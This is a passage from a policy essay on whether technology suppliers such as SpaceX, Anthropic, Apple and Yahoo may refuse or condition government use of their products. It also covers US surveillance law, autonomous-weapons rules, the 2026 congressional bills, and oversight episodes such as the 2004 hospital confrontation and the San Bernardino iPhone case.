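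The better-known episode concerns Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. In September 2022 Ukraine was planning to attack Russian ships in the port of Sevastopol. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage there because he believed the attack could provoke nuclear retaliation. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage, and that he had turned down a Ukrainian request to provide it for the attack. Isaacson later conceded that his account of a shutdown was flawed.

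In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious incident, in a story the Daily Asian Age ran as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Three people familiar with the command said that in or around late September 2022, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said the resulting communications blackout caused troops to fail to surround a Russian position in the town of Beryslav. The counteroffensive still eventually retook both Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

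SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it. Four months earlier, Musk had written about cutting service to Ukraine, "We would never do such a thing." The evidence for the order is several consistent but anonymous accounts. Reuters could not establish exactly how long the outage lasted or what prompted the order, though the three people believed that Musk feared nuclear escalation, as he had over Crimea.

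Other actions also show SpaceX's control over Starlink. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink for offensive purposes and had taken steps to prevent this. SpaceX still restricts Starlink over Russian territory. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy wants coverage there so that Ukraine can strike military and economic targets with longer-range drones, and has asked for American help in persuading Musk, according to the Associated Press' *Zelenskyy gives Ukraine's Order of Freedom award to Musk* (2026). Zelenskyy says Musk considers the idea a dangerous escalation. Earlier this year SpaceX also helped Ukraine by blocking terminals that Russian forces were using without authorization.

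Some senior US officials shared Musk's fear of nuclear war, a former White House staffer told Reuters. But if the Kherson account is accurate, one person acted on that fear without having to persuade a court, a legislature or an ally, and the soldiers who lost their connection could not tell whether the cause was a decision, a technical fault or sabotage. American officials had worked to secure Starlink for Ukraine, but they could tell the Ukrainians who called them almost nothing about the outage.

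A supplier can also use its position for reasons unrelated to preventing harm. During a public feud with Trump in 2025, Musk threatened to decommission a spacecraft that the United States uses to carry astronauts, then withdrew the threat. NASA's lawyers had to consider whether his threat counted as notice that he was ending a contract.

Starlink is strong evidence against letting a supplier interrupt a service during an operation, but weaker evidence against a supplier that states its conditions before the sale. Musk controlled a live service and could change its coverage during a battle, whereas Anthropic wrote down its two limits in advance and could not switch off Claude on the Department's systems.

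### When declining to sell becomes a veto

Henderson argues against Zegart that a refusal to deal, unlike a veto, withholds only one supplier's help and leaves the government free to do the same thing another way. He argues that Anthropic stated what it would not do, and OpenAI took its place. He compares Anthropic to a person who decides not to join the army because of how it might use him. Nobody elected that person either, but few people would say he was dictating defense policy.

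Lawfare makes the legal point that companies in a system of private property choose their customers and their terms. AFPI partly agrees, since Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. The disagreement is about suppliers that the military already depends on. O'Neill says once a company becomes intertwined with national security operations, the government may treat its conditions as a risk.

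That is a fair reason to worry about dependence, but it leaves out that the dependence began under a contract between the Department and Anthropic that had always contained the two limits. Michael says he began scrutinizing Anthropic's contracts only in August 2025. AFPI's statement describes a company that objected later, but it was the government that asked to remove existing conditions.

A supplier's refusal works more like a veto the longer the buyer would need to replace it. Ukrainian troops near Kherson had no comparable network available in the middle of an advance, so the reported shutdown was close to a veto over that operation. The Department was in a much better position, since OpenAI finalized its agreement within hours of Anthropic's exit, according to Small Wars Journal, though removing Claude from classified systems took far longer.

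If the Department can easily buy elsewhere, critics are wrong to say that Anthropic controls the military, but defenders must admit that its refusal does little to check the government. If the Department can't, the refusal is a real check and the worry about private power becomes serious. The most defensible refusal is probably one that lets the government carry on but makes it spend time and money and explain itself.

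Contracts can move a supplier toward that middle ground. Lori Garver, a former deputy administrator of NASA, responded to Musk's threat by calling for contractual assurances that he would not cut off services to the government. A similar contract for AI could require a long notice period and forbid interruptions during an operation, while letting the company decline to renew.

### Who decides what is lawful

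The executive is normally the first to apply the "lawful use" standard, even though it is one of the two parties the standard is supposed to govern. DefenseScoop describes the Department as wanting to use AI for what it "deems to be" lawful purposes. Before a surveillance program starts, government lawyers decide whether it is legal, and secrecy can keep the question out of court for years.

Thompson concedes much of this. He writes that the NSA, which is part of the Department, has interpreted surveillance law aggressively and creatively, and he shares Amodei's worry that AI removes the effort that used to limit surveillance. He would fix this with new laws and stronger oversight, because he thinks relying on an unelected executive leads toward despotism. But he doesn't explain who should limit surveillance until those laws exist, and Congress may take years to pass them.

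Michael complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" using its system. Collecting public information may well be legal, so a clause limiting the Department to lawful uses would probably not prevent it. His remark suggests that the Department wanted to keep that option, though it doesn't prove that the Department planned such a program. Zegart wrote that the Pentagon had said it was not considering either of the uses Anthropic wanted to forbid.

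The government's defenders can answer that an executive who misreads the law must answer to judges and voters, while a company that misjudges an ethical question answers only to its investors and customers. AFPI does not ask for unlimited deference. Thayer agreed with the California judge that national security can't become "a phrase that ends judicial review". The defenders' reply is a good one where courts and legislators can find out what the executive is doing.

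Elections are an imprecise way to correct a particular government program. Henderson recalls a joke from 1965 about a man who was told that if he voted for Barry Goldwater, the United States would bomb North Vietnam. He voted for Goldwater, and the United States did bomb North Vietnam, on the orders of Lyndon Johnson, who had won the election. Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defense secretary might welcome contractual limits as protection against a less scrupulous successor. A secretary could adopt such limits as internal policy, but the successor could cancel them without anyone else's agreement.

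### Governments that do not answer to voters

The legitimacy argument depends on voters, courts and a legislature, so it gives a company no reason to obey a government that has none of these. Wiblin notes that it is undemocratic states, such as China and North Korea, that claim a right to force companies to accept their terms. A developer that refused a dictator's request for surveillance software would not be overriding a decision made by voters.

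A company that sells around the world therefore can't apply the rule "let the elected government decide" without first deciding which governments qualify. Some cases are obvious. But when an elected leader has weakened the courts or jailed opponents, the company has to judge how much accountability is left, which brings back the private judgment that the rule was supposed to remove.

The other arguments are less tied to democracy. A dictator's military also needs reliable equipment, and Thompson's warning that states will not tolerate rival powers applies to any state with enough force. These arguments help predict what governments will do, but they are poor guides to whether a company should help. Aschenbrenner does rely on democratic institutions, and says the United States will need a government project "regardless of the Administration", which assumes that those institutions will restrain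 whoever wins office. That assumption is weakest under a leader who is already trying to escape their restraints, which is also when a company's refusal might matter most.

Even between democracies, the rule that elected governments should decide may not settle which government decides. Ukraine's government wants Starlink to work over Russia to help it defend Ukraine, but SpaceX is an American company, and American voters have their own interest in avoiding a nuclear war. If the US government forbade this coverage, Musk would no longer decide, but Ukrainians would still depend on somebody they had not elected.

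## The case that law should bind both, and how oversight inside the state has worked

People who hold the third view think protection from surveillance or autonomous weapons shouldn't depend on a defense secretary, who can cancel a predecessor's policy, or a chief executive, who can rewrite a usage policy. They want Congress to put the limits in a statute, which stays in force when officials change and which a company can't waive to win a contract.

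Some of them also support developer refusals. In March 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked the D.C. Circuit to hear them in support of Anthropic. In the brief attached to the ACLU's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they argue that Anthropic's advocacy for limits is critical because US law does not adequately address surveillance with AI. Gantt and Thompson, who are both wary of limits set by companies, want legislation too.

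A statute would also constrain the company. Once Congress has debated a practice and allowed it, a developer can still refuse the sale, but it can no longer claim to be filling a gap in the law. Congress could also require suppliers to give notice before they withdraw a service. The 2026 bills mainly address the government's conduct.

According to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*, the Pentagon replied that its guidelines already prohibit using AI for mass surveillance or letting it decide on its own to kill. Whether that is enough depends on what existing law allows and how long the guidelines stay in force.

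### Buying what the government would need a warrant to demand

Suppose an agency wants to know everywhere a woman took her phone last year. If it demands the records from her phone company, it generally needs a warrant, because the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the Constitution protects such a detailed history of a person's movements. But a weather app on her phone may also record her location, and the app's maker may sell the records to a data broker, which can then sell them to the agency. The ACLU argues in its brief that no federal statute prohibits agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain.

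Agencies have made such purchases for years. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Department, told Congress that it bought phone location data and did not think it needed a warrant to buy it. It added that its staff had searched the American portion only five times in two and a half years, with special permission each time. In December 2023 the director of the NSA told Senator Ron Wyden that his agency bought some records of Americans' internet traffic. The ACLU's brief also cites a 2025 news report that Immigration and Customs Enforcement planned to buy a tool that tracks hundreds of millions of phones every day.

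A data broker's file usually lists a code for each phone instead of its owner's name. But if a phone spends every night at one house and every weekday at one office, those locations reveal who owns it. Other records may show that she visited a clinic, a mosque or a union meeting, and comparing her phone's locations with those of other phones may reveal whom she met there.

If an analyst needed an hour to work this out for one phone, a million phones would take 500 analysts a year. If an AI system could do the same work for ten cents a phone, the job would cost $100,000. These figures are invented, but they illustrate Amodei's point that the labor of combining records once limited what agencies could learn.

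Everything in this example could be legal, in which case an "all lawful uses" clause would permit it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) forbids national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". But that wouldn't protect the woman in Ohio if an official had authorized the purchase and no statute prohibited it.

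Defenders of these purchases ask why the government shouldn't be able to buy what any advertiser or foreign spy agency can. The question is reasonable, and one answer is to restrict the brokers too. But the government can put someone on a watch list or arrest her after learning that she attends a mosque, which an advertiser can't do. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data that they would need a warrant to demand, but the Senate never voted on it.

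### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules on autonomous weapons come from the Department itself. Its Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, applies to weapons that can select or attack targets with some independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, says that the United States does not prohibit such weapons, contrary to many news reports.

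The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains in a separate note on the Anthropic dispute that a human must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously, without a person approving each shot. A commander could, for example, send drones into an area for two hours to destroy any tank they find.

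The Department must also test a weapon's hardware and software in realistic conditions against an adversary that adapts, and trained operators must be able to understand its controls. People who use the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military has an urgent need. The policy database AGORA lists a legislative provision that would require the Department to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days.

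The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* excludes cyber operations, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon. A language model that reads intelligence reports and suggests targets may therefore fall outside it, even if a hurried commander accepts nearly every suggestion. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

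The executive branch can change all of this without a vote in Congress. On June 5, 2026, Trump's memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the Department would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). The old version may have needed an update, since it predates the military's use of advanced language models, but the official rewriting the rules also wants to field the weapons quickly.

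The same memorandum canceled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its guidance. That guidance, which lasted less than two years, had forbidden agencies to use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. Trump's replacement does require agencies to respect civil liberties and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for doing so. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, calls this "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The text creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. The memorandum also directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or prevent its use.

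Officials can sometimes waive a rule instead of rewriting it. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that in 2026 the Department of Homeland Security gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement of its AI policy, including the list of prohibited uses. The officer has to document the reasons. The officer can't waive a law, which supports the case for setting limits by statute.

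### The bills of 2026

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on March 17, 2026, less than three weeks after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The bill would require a person to authorize any killing by the Defense Department's autonomous weapons and bar the department from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, according to *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), a release from her office. Slotkin said Congress was "behind" in setting such limits.

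Her bill's wording is softer than those bans suggest. As Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, describes it, the weapons provision forbids killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", which borrows the directive's vaguest phrase. The surveillance provision forbids using AI to spy on people in the United States without a legal reason. That would stop an agency from profiling a million phone owners if a court required a reason specific to each person, but it would leave the purchased-data gap open if any lawful purpose counted.

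Other Democrats followed with their own bills. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of June 2 would bar most fully autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance with AI, and the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons. Senator Adam Schiff wrote a bill, and Senator Mark Kelly wrote one with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed got furthest. They introduced their bill on June 8, and within two days the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee had accepted most of it into the annual defense authorization bill, which sets military policy and nearly always passes.

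The text the committee approved would turn the directive's review process into law and explain "human judgment" in more detail (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Department would also collect reports of failures and near misses. The text would rule out AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It includes Kelly's principle that people must keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force.

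But the committee also endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology. If this bill became law, Congress would have considered Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons and chosen something looser. People who hold the third view should be able to accept that, since they wanted legislators to decide. The outcome is worse for Anthropic's other limit, on domestic surveillance, because the committee's protections are less specific than those in the rival Democratic bills, and requiring only that use be lawful protects people least against surveillance.

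The bill then stalled for reasons unrelated to AI. On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed. The Democrats who blocked it objected to military action involving Iran and to the total budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days later, the House narrowly passed its own version, which requires the Department to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive but gives the Department more discretion.

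In mid-November committee staff were still negotiating a compromise, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's monthly *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress does not finish by January 3, 2027, both bills expire. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Reed is in line to chair the committee that approved his text, but his party would still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate or to override a veto. Meanwhile, on December 3 the Department published a schedule for setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command by the following October, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

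### The Justice Department confrontation of 2004

A president can also ignore a statute. After the Church Committee exposed decades of illegal spying, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The Act created a secret court to approve intelligence surveillance inside the United States and made it a crime for officials to bypass the statute. In October 2001 President George W. Bush bypassed it by authorizing the NSA program that the telephone companies helped run.

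Bush renewed the program about every 45 days, and each time the attorney general certified that it was legal. The early certifications relied on opinions by a single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo. In late 2003 Jack Goldsmith took over the office that issues such opinions. He and a colleague, Patrick Philbin, reviewed Yoo's opinions and concluded that parts of the program had no sound legal basis, especially the bulk collection of records showing who emailed whom.

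The next renewal was due in March 2004, while Attorney General John Ashcroft was in intensive care. His deputy, James Comey, acting in his place, refused to certify the program. On March 10 the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to the hospital to get Ashcroft's signature. Comey got there first. Ashcroft raised his head, told the visitors he shared Comey's objections and said Comey was now in charge.

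Bush renewed the program the next day with Gonzales's signature instead. Comey, Goldsmith, FBI director Robert Mueller and other officials prepared to resign. On March 12 Bush met Comey and Mueller and agreed to change the program. The NSA soon stopped collecting the email records in bulk.

The lawyers caught a real problem, but only about two and a half years after it began, partly because the White House had told so few people about the program. On the surveillance court, only the presiding judge knew. The lawyers' victory was also limited. Warrantless interception of some Americans' international calls continued, and in July 2004 the presiding judge approved the bulk collection of email records under a different legal theory. The New York Times revealed the interceptions in December 2005, and most people first heard about the hospital visit when Comey testified to the Senate in May 2007.

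This episode supports the statute-first view in one respect, since Goldsmith and Comey would have had less reason to object to the program without the 1978 Act. But the Act did not stop Bush from renewing the program without the Justice Department's approval. He backed down because losing so many senior officials in an election year would have hurt him politically. Comey and his colleagues were threatening to withhold their cooperation, much as Sharp described, and a president who had appointed more compliant lawyers would not have faced that threat.

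### What the surveillance court found about the FBI

Congress largely replaced the improvised program in 2008 with Section 702, an amendment to the 1978 Act. It lets the government collect messages from American companies without a warrant for each target, provided the targets are foreigners abroad. When a target exchanges messages with an American, the government collects the American's side of the exchange too. FBI staff may search the collection for an American's name or email address, but only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

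In an April 2022 opinion, Judge Rudolph Contreras of the surveillance court described the FBI's violations of this rule as "persistent and widespread", and the opinion disclosed more than 278,000 improper searches. One analyst had searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, although only eight of the search terms had a sufficient connection to foreign influence. In June 2020, FBI staff searched for 133 people arrested during the protests after George Floyd's murder.

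Justice Department reviewers found many of these searches by auditing the FBI's records and reported them to the court, so the system did catch violations, but slowly. The court had already criticized the FBI's searches in 2018, when it learned that staff had run more than 70,000 search terms linked to people with access to FBI buildings and computers. The court kept approving the program each year while the FBI promised improvements. The public learned about the protest searches in May 2023, almost three years after they happened.

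Pressure from the court and the Justice Department eventually changed the FBI's behavior. Its search software had included Section 702 data by default, so some staff searched the data without meaning to. In 2021 the FBI changed the default and began to require a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Its searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in the year ending November 2021 to about 120,000 the following year. More than half of the earlier total came from one investigation of foreign hackers, but the drop is large even without those searches. In April 2024 Congress put many of the new rules into the statute. An amendment to require a warrant for most of these searches failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212.

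Section 702 is probably the best American example of law binding both sides. A company that receives a valid order has to comply, though it can challenge the order in court, and the agencies have to follow written rules under a judge's supervision. It also has weaknesses that an AI statute could share. The court hears mainly from the government and depends on officials to report their own mistakes, so judges could learn little about violations if an administration stopped auditing. The court also supervises only what Congress has assigned to it, so an agency can buy location data from a broker without the court's approval.

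### Removing the overseers

Inspectors general audit and investigate the departments they work in. A public report issued by five of them in 2009 helped establish what had happened in the 2004 confrontation. To protect their independence, the law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one.

On January 24, 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including Robert Storch at the Department of Defense, without giving the notice the law required. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them because he could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

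Their offices continued to work. In December 2025 the Pentagon inspector general's office reported that Hegseth had broken the Department's rules by sending sensitive information about a planned strike from his personal phone. So dismissing an inspector general doesn't necessarily silence the staff, but a successor who knows the last one was dismissed may hesitate to open an inquiry into a program the president values.

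Three days after those dismissals, the administration removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. That left one member, a Republican, on a board that needs three for a quorum, so it could no longer open reviews or issue reports as a board. Two of the three sued, and a district judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful. An appeals court suspended his order that summer while the case continued.

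The board had been useful, if late. In January 2014 it concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked an adequate legal basis, and it found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the program the following year. But the program had been running since 2001, and the board examined it only after Snowden's leak made it public.

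Congress also has its own investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whom a president can't dismiss as easily. In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of officials in charge of ten of the more than 300 military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent them all, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a memo, so the officials had not necessarily broken a rule.

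The GAO found problems while the Department was still developing some of the systems, much sooner than the other checks did, but it can only recommend changes. The division that teaches the Department's staff about responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026. The administration has also proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two thirds, according to Liang. The Senate's bill would rely on that office to find out whether autonomous weapons work. Adam Smith, the Democrat in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised more public testimony from senior officials and a new investigations subcommittee in 2027. His committee can demand answers about these programs, but it will still need people inside the Department who have checked the systems.

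## Whether the state can compel a company: Apple and the FBI

Congress can restrict how agencies use AI, and inspectors can check whether they comply. But if a company won't supply something the government wants, the government can try to compel it, as the FBI did with Apple in 2016.

### What the court told Apple to build

On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, before police killed them. The next day the FBI seized Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5C. Agents had a warrant, and the county government, which employed Farook and owned the phone, consented to the search. But Farook had locked the phone with a numeric passcode.

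An iPhone encrypts its data with a key that depends on both the passcode and a secret number built into the hardware. The FBI therefore couldn't copy the data and test passcodes on a faster computer. It had to guess on the phone itself, where Apple's software imposed increasing delays, up to an hour, after several wrong guesses. The software could also make the data permanently unreadable after ten wrong guesses, and agents didn't know whether Farook had turned that setting on.

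The FBI couldn't write replacement software itself, because iPhones run only software that carries Apple's digital signature. On February 16, 2016, prosecutors asked Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge, to order Apple to help, and she signed the order the same day without hearing from Apple. The *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2016) required Apple to disable or bypass the erase function, let the FBI submit passcode guesses electronically instead of tapping them on the screen, and remove any delay between guesses beyond what the hardware needed.

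The order was useful to the FBI mainly because Farook had used only digits in his passcode. The phone's hardware needed about 80 milliseconds to check a guess, so a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes and all one million six-digit passcodes in about 22 hours. If Farook had chosen six characters from the lowercase letters and digits, there would have been about 2.2 billion combinations, and trying them all would have taken five and a half years.

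Pym tried to confine the order to one phone. Apple was to code the software with that phone's unique identifier so that it would not run on any other. The software was to load into temporary memory without changing the stored data. Apple could keep the phone at its own facility while the FBI entered guesses remotely. It could also propose a different method and report its costs to the government, and it had five business days to object that the order was unreasonably burdensome.

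On February 19, before the five days had passed, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California filed the *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), and the court scheduled a hearing for March 22. Apple asked Pym to withdraw the order.

### The All Writs Act

No statute required phone makers to help the police break into their phones, so the government relied on the All Writs Act, which Congress first passed in 1789. The Act fills gaps in federal courts' powers by letting them issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their work and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". The court had already issued a search warrant, and prosecutors said that Apple's help would make it effective.

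The leading Supreme Court decision on such orders is *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). FBI agents investigating illegal gambling wanted to record the numbers dialed on two telephone lines, using a device called a pen register. The telephone company gave the agents some help but refused to lease them the extra lines they needed to install the device without alerting the suspects. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a judge could order the company to help.

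The majority gave several reasons, which courts now treat as a test. The company was not too far removed from the case, since the suspects were apparently using its lines to commit the crime. The order imposed little burden, because the company used pen registers in its own business and the government would pay for its help. The agents had also found no other way to do the job. The Court noted that Congress had shown it approved of pen registers, but warned that judges may not impose unreasonable burdens on outsiders.

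A regulated telephone monopoly that lends police a line it already has is in a different position from a phone maker that must write software to defeat its own product's security. The two sides in the San Bernardino case argued over how much this difference mattered.

### Apple's objections

Prosecutors addressed the 1977 factors in order, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Can the Government Unlock My Cell Phone*. They said that Apple was the only company that could help, that the work would not burden it unreasonably and that the FBI needed its help to get past the phone's security. The U.S. government's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2016) claimed that Apple had "the exclusive technical means" of completing the search.

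Apple answered that selling someone a phone does not connect a company to the buyer's crimes, any more than selling a car does. It estimated that the software would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks to write. That was a small job for Apple, but the company was more worried about the steady stream of similar orders it expected if the government won. The Manhattan district attorney alone had about 175 locked iPhones waiting. To comply, Apple would have to either keep a dangerous tool safe between orders or rebuild it each time.

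Apple also argued that Congress had already considered the matter. A 1994 law requires telephone carriers to build networks that police can wiretap, but limits how far the government can dictate equipment design. Apple said that a court shouldn't use the All Writs Act, a general statute from 1789, to create a power that Congress had left out of a specific one. The government replied that congressional silence is not a prohibition, and that courts use the Act precisely where no other statute applies.

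Apple's most novel argument was that the order would compel speech. American courts have treated computer code as expression, and the First Amendment generally prevents the government from forcing people to express views they reject. Apple said that writing the software and signing it as trustworthy would force the company to contradict its belief in secure products. Prosecutors answered that the software would perform a function rather than communicate an opinion, and that nobody outside Apple would see the code.

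The government's reply was fairly persuasive for a tool that only removes a delay between passcode guesses. If every instruction to a machine were protected opinion, software would be hard to regulate. Apple's free-speech argument may be stronger for a language model, because the model produces sentences and its developer trains it to express some values and not others.

### The Brooklyn ruling

On February 29, while the California dispute was under way, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein in Brooklyn reached the opposite conclusion in a drug case. The government had applied in October 2015 for an order requiring Apple to unlock another iPhone, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*. Apple had obeyed dozens of similar orders, but this time Orenstein asked for the company's views before deciding, and it objected.

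The Brooklyn case should have been easier for the government than San Bernardino, because the phone ran an older operating system and Apple could extract data from it without writing new software. Orenstein refused to issue the order anyway. He thought the phrase "agreeable to the usages and principles of law" rules out orders that Congress has considered and declined to authorize. Otherwise, officials who failed to persuade legislators could get the same power from a judge. In a line Rozenshtein later quoted, Orenstein wrote that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

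He added that the government would lose even under the 1977 test. Apple had not taken part in the crime or obstructed the investigation. The burden on the company included working against the security it had promised its customers, as well as its engineers' time. Prosecutors had not convinced him that they needed Apple's help, because the government had given conflicting accounts of whether it could open such phones itself.

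A magistrate judge's opinion doesn't bind other courts, so Pym was free to disagree with Orenstein. Prosecutors asked a more senior judge in Brooklyn to reverse his decision, but dropped the request in April 2016 after somebody gave them the passcode.

### How the FBI got in without Apple

On March 21, the day before the California hearing, prosecutors told the court that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into Farook's phone. A week later they reported that it had worked. On March 29, Pym canceled her order and denied both sides' motions as moot (Pym, 2016, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*).

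*A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, examined how hard the FBI had looked for alternatives before telling a court that only Apple could help. The FBI unit responsible for the phone worked mainly on criminal cases. A second unit had classified hacking techniques, but its chief believed that a long-standing policy kept these out of criminal investigations. He said he began contacting outside vendors only after a managers' meeting on February 11, five days before prosecutors went to court.

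He already knew that one vendor was almost 90 percent of the way to a method for opening phones like Farook's. By his account, the vendor had set this work aside, and he asked it to finish. The vendor demonstrated the method to FBI leaders on March 20.

The Inspector General concluded that the government's statements to Congress and its first court filings were accurate when officials made them, because the FBI then had no way into the phone. But the unit responsible had not tried everything, since it had asked colleagues and other agencies only what tools they already had, not whether their vendors could build one. After a vendor found a way in, the unit's chief asked his counterpart, "Why did you do that for?" He was frustrated that the vendor's success had ended the case against Apple.

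Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, had worried that the first unit's chief knew of a solution and kept quiet because he wanted a ruling against Apple. The Inspector General found no evidence that anyone had hidden a way into the phone, but said the chief might not have been interested in every possible solution. The FBI disputed part of this account, saying the vendor had developed the method on its own initiative. That contradicts what the second unit's chief told investigators.

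In April 2016, CBS News and CNN reported on the phone's contents, citing unnamed officials. CBS News reported that investigators had found nothing of real significance so far. CNN's sources said the data had helped answer some remaining questions, such as whether the attackers had been in touch with other supporters of the Islamic State. The phone apparently did not reveal another plot.

Julian Sanchez, a privacy researcher at the Cato Institute, observed that the government's briefs repeated versions of the claim that only Apple could help until the government abruptly dropped the case. A judge usually has to trust the government on this point, because only the government knows what its own technicians can do. In this case the government made the claim sincerely, but it stopped being true within five weeks. An AI developer facing such an order could more easily contest the claim that its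 help was necessary if a rival were openly offering to do the same work.

Two magistrate judges disagreed about whether the government could compel Apple to help, and no appellate court ruled on the question. Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein circulated a bill that would have required companies to give courts readable data, but it never came to a vote. Apple did not have to write the software, but the FBI soon got into the phone without it.

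### Yahoo's defeat in secret

The government had much more success compelling Yahoo, which challenged a surveillance order in secret courts in 2007 and 2008 and lost. In August 2007, Congress had passed a temporary law that let the government demand the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. Yahoo refused, arguing that the demands violated its users' constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

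The surveillance court ruled that Yahoo had to comply. After Yahoo decided to appeal, the government threatened it with fines, and the company began to hand over data, according to The Week's *Yahoo was told to give user data to U.S. government*. DW's *US threatened Yahoo fines on emails* (2014) reports that the government asked for a daily fine of $250,000 that would double every week.

At that rate Yahoo would have owed $1.75 million after one week, about $26 million after four, and about $7.2 billion after twelve, roughly its entire revenue for 2008. It could have afforded to refuse for a few days, but not throughout its appeal, which it lost that August.

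After its victory, the government used documents from the case, with the court's permission, to persuade technology firms that had not gone to court to turn over customer data, according to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. The public learned about the threatened fines only in September 2014, when the court released part of the record. ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government* reports that Yahoo's general counsel, Ron Bell, said some of the record was still classified and unknown even to his team.

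The government had two advantages against Yahoo that it lacked against Apple. A recent statute explicitly required companies to cooperate, so the government didn't have to rely on a broad reading of an old one. And Yahoo already had the messages and could read them, whereas Apple would have had to write new software. Unlike Yahoo, Apple could also fight in public, and it published an open letter to its customers on the day of Pym's order.

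### Britain's secret notice to Apple

Britain has passed the kind of law that Congress didn't. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the ability to hand over data when officials obtain a warrant. The company generally may not reveal that it has received the notice.

In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple such a notice. It concerned iCloud, Apple's online storage service, and its optional Advanced Data Protection feature. With the feature on, only the user's devices hold the keys to most of the user's iCloud data, so Apple can't read that data even if a court orders it to. The notice leaked to the Washington Post. In February Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain and said it had never built "a backdoor or master key" and never would. British users kept this protection for the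 15 categories of data that Apple encrypts this way by default.

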